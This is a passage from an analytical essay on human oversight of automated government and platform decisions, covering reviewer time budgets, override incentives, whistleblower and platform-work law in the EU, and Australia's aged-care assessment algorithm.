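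In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies mainly responsible, because they chose to put such a system into use. He thinks oversight rules would weaken the accountability of people like them even if reviewers were good at their work. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) names the related habit of mentioning a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without saying what the human does.

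This second argument is stronger against Article 22 than against Article 14. Under Article 22, a reviewer's involvement can take a decision outside the restriction, so a deployer gains a lot by adding one. Article 14 presents oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements. An agency can still use its reviewers to avoid responsibility, but it has less justification for doing so under Article 14.

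The first argument is most convincing where the software makes a forecast. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will commit another crime, so a judge who disagrees with the score is relying on another forecast. Many benefit refusals, however, depend on facts that a person can check. A reviewer who phones an employer may learn that the wages in the file belong to someone else with the same name, and she doesn't have to predict better than the software to do this. Green also mentions an exception to the pattern he describes. An evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that child-welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

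He would keep reviewers, but an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This would place the burden of proof on the agency, which can now usually assume that its reviewers are effective.

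### Experiments on people overseeing software

In 2019, Green and Chen published experiments on how people use algorithmic advice when they make predictions. According to Green's summary of these and similar studies, the advice could make people's predictions more accurate, but people were usually bad at judging when to depart from it. They also showed racial bias in how they used the advice, and explanations didn't help them use it better. Requiring people to record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can help.

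Better software may not solve the problem. Wilson and colleagues describe a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks. Combining the two lowered performance where the AI outperformed people and raised it where the AI did not. If an agency improves its software without changing its review process, the review may therefore start to make its decisions worse. The finding also suggests that reviewers should concentrate on files where they can discover information the software lacks.

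A more recent experiment, *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when software narrows the overseer's choices. In it, 274 people watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action. Every group saw six actions on the screen, but depending on the group, the software let participants select six, four, two or one of them. Participants could also reject every action. In the first nine videos they could select a correct action, but in the tenth the drone crashed whatever they chose.

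People given a single option chose faster and more accurately than those given two, four or six, but they felt less responsible for the crash. Sense of responsibility did not differ significantly among the other three groups, so two options were enough to preserve it, but only the single option improved accuracy.

Faas and colleagues measured feelings of responsibility, which people can have without being responsible. The participants were not trained overseers, and no real drones or incomes were at stake. The experiment still gives an agency a reason to check which options its approval screen offers. If a reviewer can only approve a refusal or refer it to a manager, and referral delays the claimant's payment by six weeks, she will approve most refusals. Faas and colleagues call an option that can't resolve the situation a pseudo-choice, and they argue that offering one should not satisfy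 the AI Act.

### The time for 20,000 refusals

The invented agency employs four reviewers, each with 1,600 hours a year to spend on files. Their combined 6,400 hours allow 19.2 minutes for each of the 20,000 refusals. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, the agency needs 10,000 hours, or 6.25 reviewers.

With only four reviewers, it could check 12,800 refusals properly and leave 7,200 unchecked. If the wrong refusals are spread evenly, 720 people entitled to the money would be among those 7,200. Alternatively, the reviewers could check every file by spending 19.2 minutes on each and skipping some steps. The harm would depend on which steps they skip. If they stop telephoning employers, they will miss the errors that only a call would reveal, which may be the ones the software was least able to avoid.

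The 6.25 reviewers are a minimum. If they spend a fifth of their 1,600 hours on training and meetings, the agency needs 7.8 reviewers. If they also review the 80,000 grants at 30 minutes each, it needs more than 31, before allowing for training and meetings. The 30 minutes is also an assumption. A real agency would have to find the right number by timing careful reviewers on files whose correct outcome it already knew.

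At best, the 10,000 hours of review correct 2,000 wrong refusals, or one every five hours. Five hours seems worth spending when somebody's income is at stake. With the near-perfect machine, which makes 18,010 refusals and gets ten of them wrong, a full review would take about 900 hours per error, and the agency could reasonably look for a faster method.

One option is to audit the system by reviewing a sample of its decisions. Reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen refusals at 30 minutes each would take 500 hours, and if the reviewers recognise errors reliably, they could estimate the original software's error rate to within about two percentage points. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that agencies can often reuse an evaluation of a whole system across many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of decisions. But the sample would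 include only about 100 of the 2,000 people wrongly refused, and the rest would benefit only if the agency used what it learned to find them.

### Testing whether the review works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of how well the oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the agency has trained its four reviewers and given them an override button, but it could not show how many wrong refusals they catch.

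The share of outputs that reviewers override does not show how carefully they review. Suppose the agency employs one of two teams, each of which overrides 2,000 of the 20,000 refusals. Team A chooses which to override by reviewing the files carefully, while Team B picks files at random.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals overridden | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 1,600 | 200 |
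| Correct refusals overturned | 400 | 1,800 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 800 | 3,600 |

Both teams override 10 per cent of the software's decisions, the same as its true error rate. Yet Team A reduces the number of wrong decisions from 2,000 to 800, while Team B nearly doubles it.

A very low override rate may only mean that the software is good. Yet Green notes that some regulators' guidance would treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. Reviewers of near-perfect software would then appear to be approving its decisions without checking them, and they might start to overturn correct refusals just to appear independent. Green adds that if an agency trusts its software so little that it expects frequent overrides, it should improve the software or stop using it.

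Time per file can expose the worst reviews, since nobody reads a set of payslips in ten seconds, but it is otherwise a poor measure of quality. A reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. An average of 19.2 minutes could also mean two minutes on each of 18,000 files and almost three hours on each of the other 2,000. That would be excellent practice if the 2,000 were the doubtful files, but terrible practice if the reviewer had chosen them by surname. In the drone experiment, the fastest group was also the most accurate, because the software had already made the choice for them.

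A more direct test is to plant files with a known answer among the real ones. The agency might insert 100 refusals it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 70, the agency could infer that they also catch about 1,400 of the 2,000 real errors. It should plant correct refusals too, because otherwise a reviewer who overrides every refusal would get a perfect score.

The inference fails if the planted errors are unlike the real ones. An agency can plant only mistakes it knows how to recognise, such as an income with an extra zero. Real errors may come from a provision that the whole office misreads, including the people who wrote the test. Reviewers may also work more carefully if they know a test is under way, or learn to spot the planted files, so the agency would have to vary the files and keep the test dates secret.

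To avoid some of these problems, the agency could have a second reviewer decide a random sample of cases using the original documents, without seeing the software's output or the first reviewer's decision. Baum and Laux recommend a similar approach, with mechanisms that reveal disagreement between an overseer's judgment and an independent benchmark. If the two reviewers disagree, at least one is wrong or the rule is unclear. Even when they agree, they may share a misreading, so a lawyer from outside the office should also review some of the files.

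None of these tests establishes how good human review has to be. Baum and Laux acknowledge that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", and the agency will have to defend the threshold it picks. It could at least publish how many wrong refusals it expects to remain after review, which would be more useful to claimants than an assurance that a human checks every file.

### Whether discretion brings back prejudice

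A reviewer with real authority can use it badly, as the Dutch officials did when they awarded a girl less because she could sew. Green himself reports that judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. He also observes that policymakers want oversight to provide both the consistency of rules and the flexibility of discretion, but do not acknowledge that these conflict.

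Still, an agency can let a reviewer reach a different decision and set limits on how she does so. It can require her to tie each override to the statute, and it can compare how often she overrides for different groups of claimants. Some agencies make staff justify overrides in writing and get a supervisor's approval, a practice Green thinks deserves evaluation. But if agreeing takes one click and overriding takes a page and a manager's signature, reviewers have a strong reason to agree, even where nobody penalises them for overriding. Asking for short reasons either way would be fairer. At five extra minutes per file, the agency would need roughly one more reviewer.

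The judges did harm by turning releases into detentions. An agency could also limit overrides to one direction, letting reviewers turn refusals into grants but not the reverse, so that a prejudiced reviewer could not take money from anyone the software had approved. Reviewers could still look harder for reasons to help claimants they liked, so the agency would still need to compare their overrides across groups.

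How much discretion a reviewer should have depends on the rule. If the rule asks whether someone earned more than a fixed sum last month, the reviewer should check the facts and have almost no say in what follows from them. If the law makes an exception for "exceptional hardship", somebody has to decide what counts. Software that applies one reading of that phrase consistently may refuse everyone whose hardship its designers did not foresee. The risk of prejudice is therefore a good reason to narrow a reviewer's authority where the criteria are settled, but not to deny her time, information or training, since a hurried and ill-informed reviewer is hardly less likely to fall back on prejudice.

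### If only this condition fails

Suppose the agency meets the other four conditions but gives its reviewers two minutes per file. Suppose also that 1,500 of the 2,000 wrong refusals occur because the software uses last year's tax record instead of this month's payslips. The other 500 each result from facts specific to one claimant, such as the wages that belonged to somebody with the same name.

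The 1,500 people refused under the tax-record rule can do fairly well, because they can challenge it together, someone in the agency has the power to change it, and the agency will repay them. Careful review might not have helped them much, since a reviewer told to apply the rule would find nothing wrong with any of the refusals. Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* that many bad outcomes occur when a system works exactly as its designers intended, and that a reviewer at the end of the process sees only the effects of earlier choices.

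The 500 people wrongly refused can't mount a challenge as a group, because they share no faulty rule. Each has to appeal alone to a reviewer who has two minutes and sees the same mistaken wages that the software used. The reviewer may well confirm the refusal in good faith. The agency is willing to repay anyone it has wrongly refused, but nobody there has time to find out who they are. If one of them asks why she got nothing, the agency can give her the rule and the figures it used, but it can't tell her that anyone has considered whether the figures are hers.

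## Protection from retaliation for those who override, report or appeal

A reviewer may have the time to read a file and the authority to change the decision, yet leave a wrong refusal in place because changing it would hurt her career. Her manager might mark her down for slow work, or give the next promotion to someone who causes less trouble. Strictly, retaliation is punishment for questioning the system, but a disadvantage not meant as punishment can deter people just as much.

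Three groups risk retaliation. Reviewers who override the software depend on the deployer for their pay and careers. So do staff who report faults, such as a programmer who notices that the software reads the wrong year's tax record. Their reports may also embarrass everyone who approved the rule. People who appeal don't usually work for the deployer, but a claimant needs next month's payment from the agency she is accusing of a mistake.

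### What an override costs the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer overrides the software when p × B is greater than C, where p is the chance, in her judgment, that the output is wrong, B is the value she puts on correcting it, and C is the harm she personally suffers by overriding it. In an invented example, B is 10. If C is 1, she overrides whenever she sees more than a 10 per cent chance that the output is wrong. If C rises to 6, her threshold rises to 60 per cent, so she accepts some outputs that she thinks are probably wrong. If C is above 10, she won't override even when she is certain the output is wrong.

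A deployer can raise C without threatening anybody. At the invented benefits agency, each of the four reviewers has time to review 5,000 refusals a year, at 19.2 minutes each. Suppose the agency makes that number the annual target and requires half an hour of extra forms for each override. A reviewer who overrides one refusal in ten will finish only about 4,320 and miss the target by almost 14 per cent, while a colleague who always agrees with the software will meet it. The agency could still truthfully report that it has never disciplined anyone for an override. Crediting the extra half hour towards the target would remove most of the problem.

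Real reviewers don't calculate like this, and some will do what they think is right regardless of the consequences for themselves. The rule also leaves out the harm of overturning a correct decision, which matters for careless overrides. But it shows why training reviewers to spot errors may achieve little on its own. Training makes p more accurate, but a reviewer whose threshold is 60 per cent will still let a decision stand when they have good reason to think it is 50 per cent likely to be wrong.

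### Overrides as a limited budget

In some offices, a manager may accept five overrides from a reviewer in a month but start asking questions at the sixth. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this kind of situation mathematically. A caseworker follows a default rule over a fixed number of periods and may depart from it only a limited number of times. In each period, she sees how much good an override would do, then decides whether to use one or save it. Her best policy is to override only if the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping that override for later. This threshold depends on how many periods and overrides she has left.

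For example, suppose she has two files to decide and can override only once. For each file, there is a one-half chance that overriding would gain nothing, a one-quarter chance of a gain of 2, and a one-quarter chance of a gain of 10. Saving the override for the second file is worth 3 on average, since a quarter of 2 plus a quarter of 10 is 3. If overriding in the first file would gain 2, she should therefore save the override, even though she knows it would help.

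If all the gains are multiplied by 100, overriding the first file gains 200, but saving the override is worth 300, so she still leaves the file alone. Pokharel and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the rate of overriding depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not its scale. Under the p × B rule, by contrast, C stays fixed, so higher stakes make an override more likely. But if a manager tolerates only a certain number of overrides, making every decision more important to claimants won't get more decisions corrected.

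How long a caseworker should wait before using an override depends on how the gains from overrides are distributed. If most gains are modest but a few are enormous, she should hold back for the rare emergency. At a benefits agency with an unofficial quota on overrides, a conscientious reviewer might save hers for families facing eviction and knowingly let smaller underpayments stand.

Pokharel and colleagues compare the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They were not using an algorithm, so the researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 household characteristics to reconstruct the usual placement, and counted departures from it as overrides. When more households had recently left transitional housing, caseworkers were less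 likely to place a household in a shelter if the tree predicted transitional housing. An increase of one standard deviation (4.4 exits in the previous week) was associated with 19 per cent lower odds of this kind of override. The odds of any override were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.

These results fit the idea that caseworkers ration their discretion, but they are weak evidence about retaliation. The scarce resource was housing, and the records don't show what managers thought of each departure. The Monday pattern might reflect difficult cases that had waited over the weekend. Pokharel and colleagues treat the association with free places as a consistency check, since other accounts of scarcity would predict it too.

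### What happens to internal warnings

Unlike an override, which changes one decision, a report changes nothing until someone with more power acts on it. Staff therefore have reason to report when p × q × B is greater than C, where p is the probability that the fault is real, q is the probability that somebody will act on the report, B is the benefit of correcting the fault, and C is the personal harm from reporting it. If an employee is 90 per cent sure of a fault worth 10 to correct, but sees only a 5 per cent chance that anyone will act, the expected benefit is 0.45, so even a personal harm of 1 is enough to keep her quiet.

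*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story from the Qin court in ancient China. The chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, some kept silent, and he later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. Niu argues that accurate information stops reaching the top once the harm from telling the truth outweighs the benefit of the correction. In modern offices, that harm is a damaged reputation or being seen as obstructive. Niu also finds that states with more administrative capacity and digitalisation have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. These states may be better at keeping failures out of sight, or they may have fewer of them.

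The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is better documented. The tax authority's benefits office stopped or reclaimed payments from many thousands of parents, often because it wrongly suspected fraud or had found small mistakes in their paperwork. It also used risk-scoring software to select claims for checking. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the office, wrote a memo about a group of families whose payments the office had stopped in 2014. She concluded that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

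In November 2020, Palmen testified before the parliamentary committee that questioned officials and ministers under oath. The committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), appeared that December, and the government resigned the following month. By then the families had begun to receive compensation, but only after an outside advisory committee recommended it in November 2019, more than two and a half years after the memo.

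Protecting Palmen's job would not by itself have got those families their money sooner. Her memo reached people who could have acted on it, but nobody was obliged to give her a reasoned reply. A rule against retaliation lowers C, but it has little effect on q unless somebody also has to respond to the warning.

### Whistleblower rules under the AI Act

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive partly addresses both problems. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. That protection dates from 2 August 2026, when the EU's AI Office and national authorities began to enforce the Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

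According to Koivula and Koch's guide for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, the directive forbids dismissal and lesser penalties such as demotion, a pay cut, a transfer of duties or harassment. If a whistleblower suffers any of these, the employer has to prove that her report was not the reason. She is protected even if her information was wrong, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe it was true. Contractors, job applicants and former employees have the same protection.

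Organisations with 50 or more employees must set up a channel for internal reports, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. A whistleblower may go straight to a public authority instead. If the response is inadequate, she may be able to go to the press, though countries have implemented this option differently. The AI Office has its own confidential reporting tool. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office has up to fourteen working days to tell the whistleblower whether it can handle her case.

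These rules leave several gaps for the staff of a benefits agency. The directive protects reports about breaches of EU law in listed fields, but entitlement to benefits is largely a matter of national law. A memo like Palmen's might therefore fall outside the directive unless the problem also involved something like data protection, although governments may extend the protection further. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so a reviewer who complains today that she has no time to read her files can't yet cite a breach of them. An ordinary override is not a report of a breach, so the whistleblower rules don't protect a reviewer for correcting 500 refusals a year.

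### People who appeal

The whistleblower rules protect people who learn of a breach through their work, so they don't cover a claimant who appeals against the refusal of her own claim. They can protect a self-employed driver who reports a breach of EU law, but not one who merely disputes her own deactivation. Claimants and drivers also have their own reasons to keep quiet. A claimant who receives half the benefit she is owed may sensibly decide not to appeal if an appeal lets the agency reopen the whole claim, because she could lose the half she has. The agency could promise that an appeal will never leave her worse off. It would then sometimes have to keep paying an award it knew was too high, which seems acceptable if such cases are rare.

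Platform workers have more to fear, because the company they complain about also distributes their work. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) notes that these workers can lose their income overnight when an app deactivates their account. ETUC's *Clock ticking for national governments on platform directive* reports that a rider spoke anonymously at a trade union conference to avoid the reprisals that other platform workers had faced.

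A platform can also penalise people without anyone deciding to. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system for ranking Italian riders was discriminatory. The software lowered a rider's standing for missing a booked shift, whatever the reason, so a rider on strike lost priority for future shifts even if no manager knew about the strike.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*) protects reviewers more explicitly than the AI Act does. Article 10 requires platforms to oversee the effects of their automated decisions and, with workers' representatives, evaluate those effects at least every two years. Platforms must assign enough people with the competence, training and authority to override a decision. The directive also protects these people from "dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse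 treatment" for exercising their functions.

If the overseers find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of a worker's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, and if appropriate change the system or stop using it. The article also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account.

The words "other adverse treatment" could cover a bonus that a platform withholds because someone overrode too often. They less clearly cover a uniform throughput target, since a platform can argue that it treats every overseer alike. It is also unclear whether the protection covers the person who decides on account closures, unless the platform has also put her in charge of oversight. Article 11 requires the contact person who explains decisions to workers to have training and authority, but it does not protect her from dismissal.

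Articles 22 and 23 protect the workers themselves. Platforms may not treat them badly for lodging a complaint or bringing proceedings, and may not terminate their contracts, or prepare to, for exercising their rights under the directive. A driver who suspects this can demand written reasons. If she establishes facts that suggest retaliation, the platform generally must prove it had another reason.

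That shift in the burden of proof applies only to termination and equivalent measures. If the app offers a driver fewer jobs after she complains, Article 22 still forbids the treatment, but the directive doesn't require the platform to disprove the connection, so she would have to show that the drop was caused by her complaint rather than by demand, the weather or her ratings. A court can order the platform to disclose the evidence, which may be her only realistic way to find out why. Overseers have a similar difficulty, because the shift in Article 23 covers only people who perform platform work.

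EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to bring the laws required by the directive into force. Four of the 27 met the deadline, according to Stawiska's report for EUobserver, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026). 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Several other countries, including Sweden and Bulgaria, had already met some of the directive's requirements.

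Even the figure of four is a slight overstatement. Lithuania's parliament voted only on the day before the deadline, and according to tv3.lt's *Pavežėjams ir kurjeriams*, there will be no fines for violations until 2028. 15min's *Nuo sausio* reports that the changes start in January, so Lithuania had adopted its law by the deadline but not yet brought it into force. Estonia chose the minimum the directive allows after lobbying by platforms, according to ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers*.

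A worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until her country has put it into national law, so in most of the EU these protections don't yet give her a claim against a platform. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch counted eight governments that had not even published a draft, including Germany's (*EU*, 2026). The European Commission can take governments that miss a deadline to court, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing the whistleblower directive.

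### Protection and blame

Protection from retaliation doesn't remove the danger that Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. The operators, who had no direct indicator of the valve's position, made the accident worse by reducing the flow of cooling water, and much of the blame fell on them.

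While an automated benefits system seems to be working, a reviewer's manager may penalise her for overriding it too often. If a newspaper later discovers that the system wrongly refused 2,000 claims, the agency may blame her for not overriding it enough, since her name is on those decisions. Protecting only overrides would leave her open to this blame.

Shielding her from every consequence would be a mistake too. On Bovens's definition, someone who can't face consequences isn't accountable, and the refused claimants would have one fewer person to hold to account. It would be fairer to make her answer for what she controlled. If she had 30 minutes and the payslips but didn't open them, she is responsible for the failure. If the agency gave her only two minutes, the manager who set that limit should answer for what she missed. To tell which happened, an investigator needs her signature and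 a record of the evidence on her screen and the time she had.

Critics of strong protection worry that it would also shelter careless and prejudiced reviewers. The American judges who overrode recommendations for release, often to the disadvantage of Black defendants, were using the kind of authority that protection would make safer to exercise. The original rule also seems to invite carelessness. With B at 10 and C at 1, a reviewer overrides when the chance of error is 11 per cent, so about nine in ten of her overrides at that level would overturn a correct decision.

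That happens because the rule leaves out the harm of a mistaken override. Let D be the weight she gives to the harm of overturning a correct decision. She then overrides when p × B is greater than C + (1 − p) × D. If B and D are both 10 and C is zero, her threshold is 50 per cent, and she overrides whenever she thinks the software is more likely wrong than right. Raising C to 6 raises the threshold to 80 per cent. A deployer can therefore remove the penalty for overriding and still expect her to take mistaken overrides seriously.

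The deployer should therefore judge a reviewer on the quality of her decisions, not on how often she disagrees with the software. It also has to check her agreements as closely as her overrides, because if it audits only the overrides, agreeing becomes the safe choice again. Single mistakes are a poor basis for discipline. Even the careful team in the earlier comparison overturned 400 correct refusals, and an agency that punished each of those mistakes would soon teach its best reviewers to approve whatever the software decides. The agency can still dismiss a reviewer who invents evidence or repeatedly treats similar claimants differently by ethnicity.

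Protection from retaliation would still keep some bad reviewers in their jobs. An employer that has to prove its reasons will sometimes fail to remove a reviewer who should be removed, particularly if it kept poor records. The people harmed by that reviewer's decisions need a way to challenge the reviewer's overrides as well as the software's decisions.

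## Effective control over decisions, rules and the system itself

A reviewer who has nothing to fear from overriding the software still cannot do so if the law or the program gives her no way to change the result. Effective control covers power over individual decisions, the rules behind them and the whole system. Someone who has one of these powers often lacks the other two.

At the hypothetical benefits agency, a reviewer who can override decisions can correct any of the 2,000 wrong refusals, one at a time. Someone who can change the tax-record rule can prevent the 1,500 wrong refusals it causes, but not the other 500, which each depend on facts about one claimant. Someone who can switch the software off can prevent all the wrong refusals it would make, but doing so also delays 80,000 payments.

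### Control in law and control in practice

A person who has a legal power may be unable to use it, or may take months to do so. The invented agency's director may have the legal authority to reconsider any claim, but she doesn't know which of the 20,000 refusals to reopen. The minister may be able to replace the tax-record rule by signing an order, but the software will apply the old rule until a programmer rewrites the code and somebody tests it. If that takes nine months, the agency will wrongly refuse another 1,125 people under the old rule.

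In a similar case, Australia's Parliament changed the law so that officials had to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling their payments, but the two responsible agencies did not update their software, according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found that the system went on cancelling payments automatically between April 2022 and July 2024, without the oversight the law required. For more than two years, Parliament's change made no difference to the people whose payments stopped. Deloitte, in a review quoted by IDM, called the computer system "increasingly unstable", and an agency has good reason to be nervous about altering an unstable system.

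A system that is legally easy to stop can be nearly impossible to stop in practice. The invented agency would need more than 31 reviewers to decide 100,000 claims by hand if it turned off its software, and it employs four. A more realistic option is a partial stop, in which the software keeps granting claims but the agency holds every refusal that relied on the tax record until someone has looked at the payslips. The agency has to build that option in advance and decide then who may use it and on what evidence.

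### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) consider what it takes for people to control a system that nobody is steering from moment to moment, mainly with autonomous weapons in mind. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. From this they derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

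The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. It doesn't require anyone to be watching. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

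A benefit for people on low incomes exists because they need money now. Software that uses this month's payslips responds to that reason, since its output changes when the wages stop. If it used last year's tax record instead, it would not respond to that reason, because a claimant who lost her job in January would still appear to have her old income. The agency would then fail the tracking condition unless its reviewers caught such cases reliably enough to compensate.

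Tracing could fail there too, because it requires one person who both understands how the system works and accepts responsibility for it. The programmers might know which tax record the software reads but see themselves as carrying out an order, while the director might accept responsibility for the system but never have learned which record it reads.

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons a system should track. It mentions the people who design and deploy the system, but in welfare these are not the people the system governs. If a finance ministry mostly wanted to keep spending down, software that refused a tenth of entitled claimants might track the ministry's reasons very well. For a public benefit, the purpose of the statute is a better starting point, although ministries and claimants will also disagree about what that purpose is.

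*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on what makes an individual overseer effective. She needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable "epistemic access" to the situation (the ability to find out what matters), control over her own actions, and intentions that fit her role. A benefits reviewer has causal power if her override actually leads to a payment, and epistemic access if she can see the payslips. She may lose control over her own actions at the end of an exhausting day. Her intentions no longer fit her role if she approves refusals mainly to please her manager, so fear of retaliation can make oversight ineffective even when the other conditions are met.

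The same person must meet all four conditions. Otherwise, an organisation could easily give causal power to one office and epistemic access to another, and report that it has both.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Australia subsidises care for older people in their own homes through Support at Home, a programme that began on 1 November 2025. A trained assessor interviews the applicant and records the answers in a digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. The assessor can use up to 11 clinically validated instruments within it, such as scales for continence, depression and mobility. According to ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a rules-based algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level. A second algorithm sets the applicant's priority, which affects how long they wait.

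There are eight funding levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level can change the amount by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to an analysis in Hindustan Times, *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. Ideally, according to the same analysis, designers would build such a tool by assessing many people, recording the services they receive, and checking which services led to good outcomes. The analysis found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with given answers would need.

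The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers, explains that an official called an assessment delegate decides the level under section 78 of the Aged Care Act. But the delegate must follow the method in the rules, which for home support is the algorithm. In Baum and Laux's terms, the delegate is a gate, with no control over the level assigned.

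Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early guidance had promised assessors an override. The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* traces the decision to forbid it to the government's 2024–25 Budget process. Many assessors may have learned of the decision only at the last moment. On 31 October 2025, the day before the launch, the department released a new assessment manual and prepared talking points for calls to the assessment organisations. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend certain short-term care or a place in a care home, but not to change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. The department called this a clarification and said it would make outcomes consistent and equitable.

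Its talking points also mentioned that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments. These came from a three-month trial in 2023, and the consultancy Taylor Fry had reviewed the data. In the review, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing has released, Taylor Fry considered it prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected anyone's funding, and urged the department to validate the data further. The review's scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker, so the trial of the questions, though large, gave no support to the ban on overrides.

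### What the review figures cover

Liao reports 989 requests for review between the launch and early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old arrangements. The department had finalised 606 of the 989 by early June.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published breakdown | 65 |

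The department changed the decision in 59 per cent of the 224 cases that it affirmed or changed, but in only 22 per cent of all the cases it finalised, including withdrawn ones. Neither figure is an error rate for the tool, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result, and a withdrawal may mean that the applicant gave up or that somebody fixed the problem informally. It is also unclear how many of the 132 changes corrected an assessor's answers and how many exposed a fault in the algorithm.

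Review requests are also few compared with assessments. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If they kept up a similar pace, probably fewer than one applicant in a hundred asked for a review. Most people may have been satisfied, or they may have been unable to tell whether they had grounds to complain, since applicants often don't know which answers led to their level.

### The Ombudsman's report and the government's reply

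In April 2026, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments. The human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed it in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). In his report, published on 26 October, Anderson found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions, even when they judged them clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

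Anderson wrote that the department had misunderstood important parts of its own legal rules for the system and might still misunderstand them, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The trials and consultations it cited in its defence had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had also failed to check whether all the contractors' assessors held the required clinical qualifications, as UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports, and it had made too little use of complaints to detect faults. It had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use this to reproduce results.

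The investigation did not measure the tool's clinical accuracy, so it does not establish how often the levels were wrong. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* describes one complaint, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite extensive needs. One case can't show how common such cases are. The report is much stronger evidence that nobody could correct a wrong result than that wrong results were frequent.

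Of Anderson's ten recommendations, the most important for control is to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to a narrower process, announced in July, through which assessors can refer complex cases to it. Liao explains that assessors can change the system's inputs, but the algorithm still sets the funding. EconoTimes reports that the government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year.

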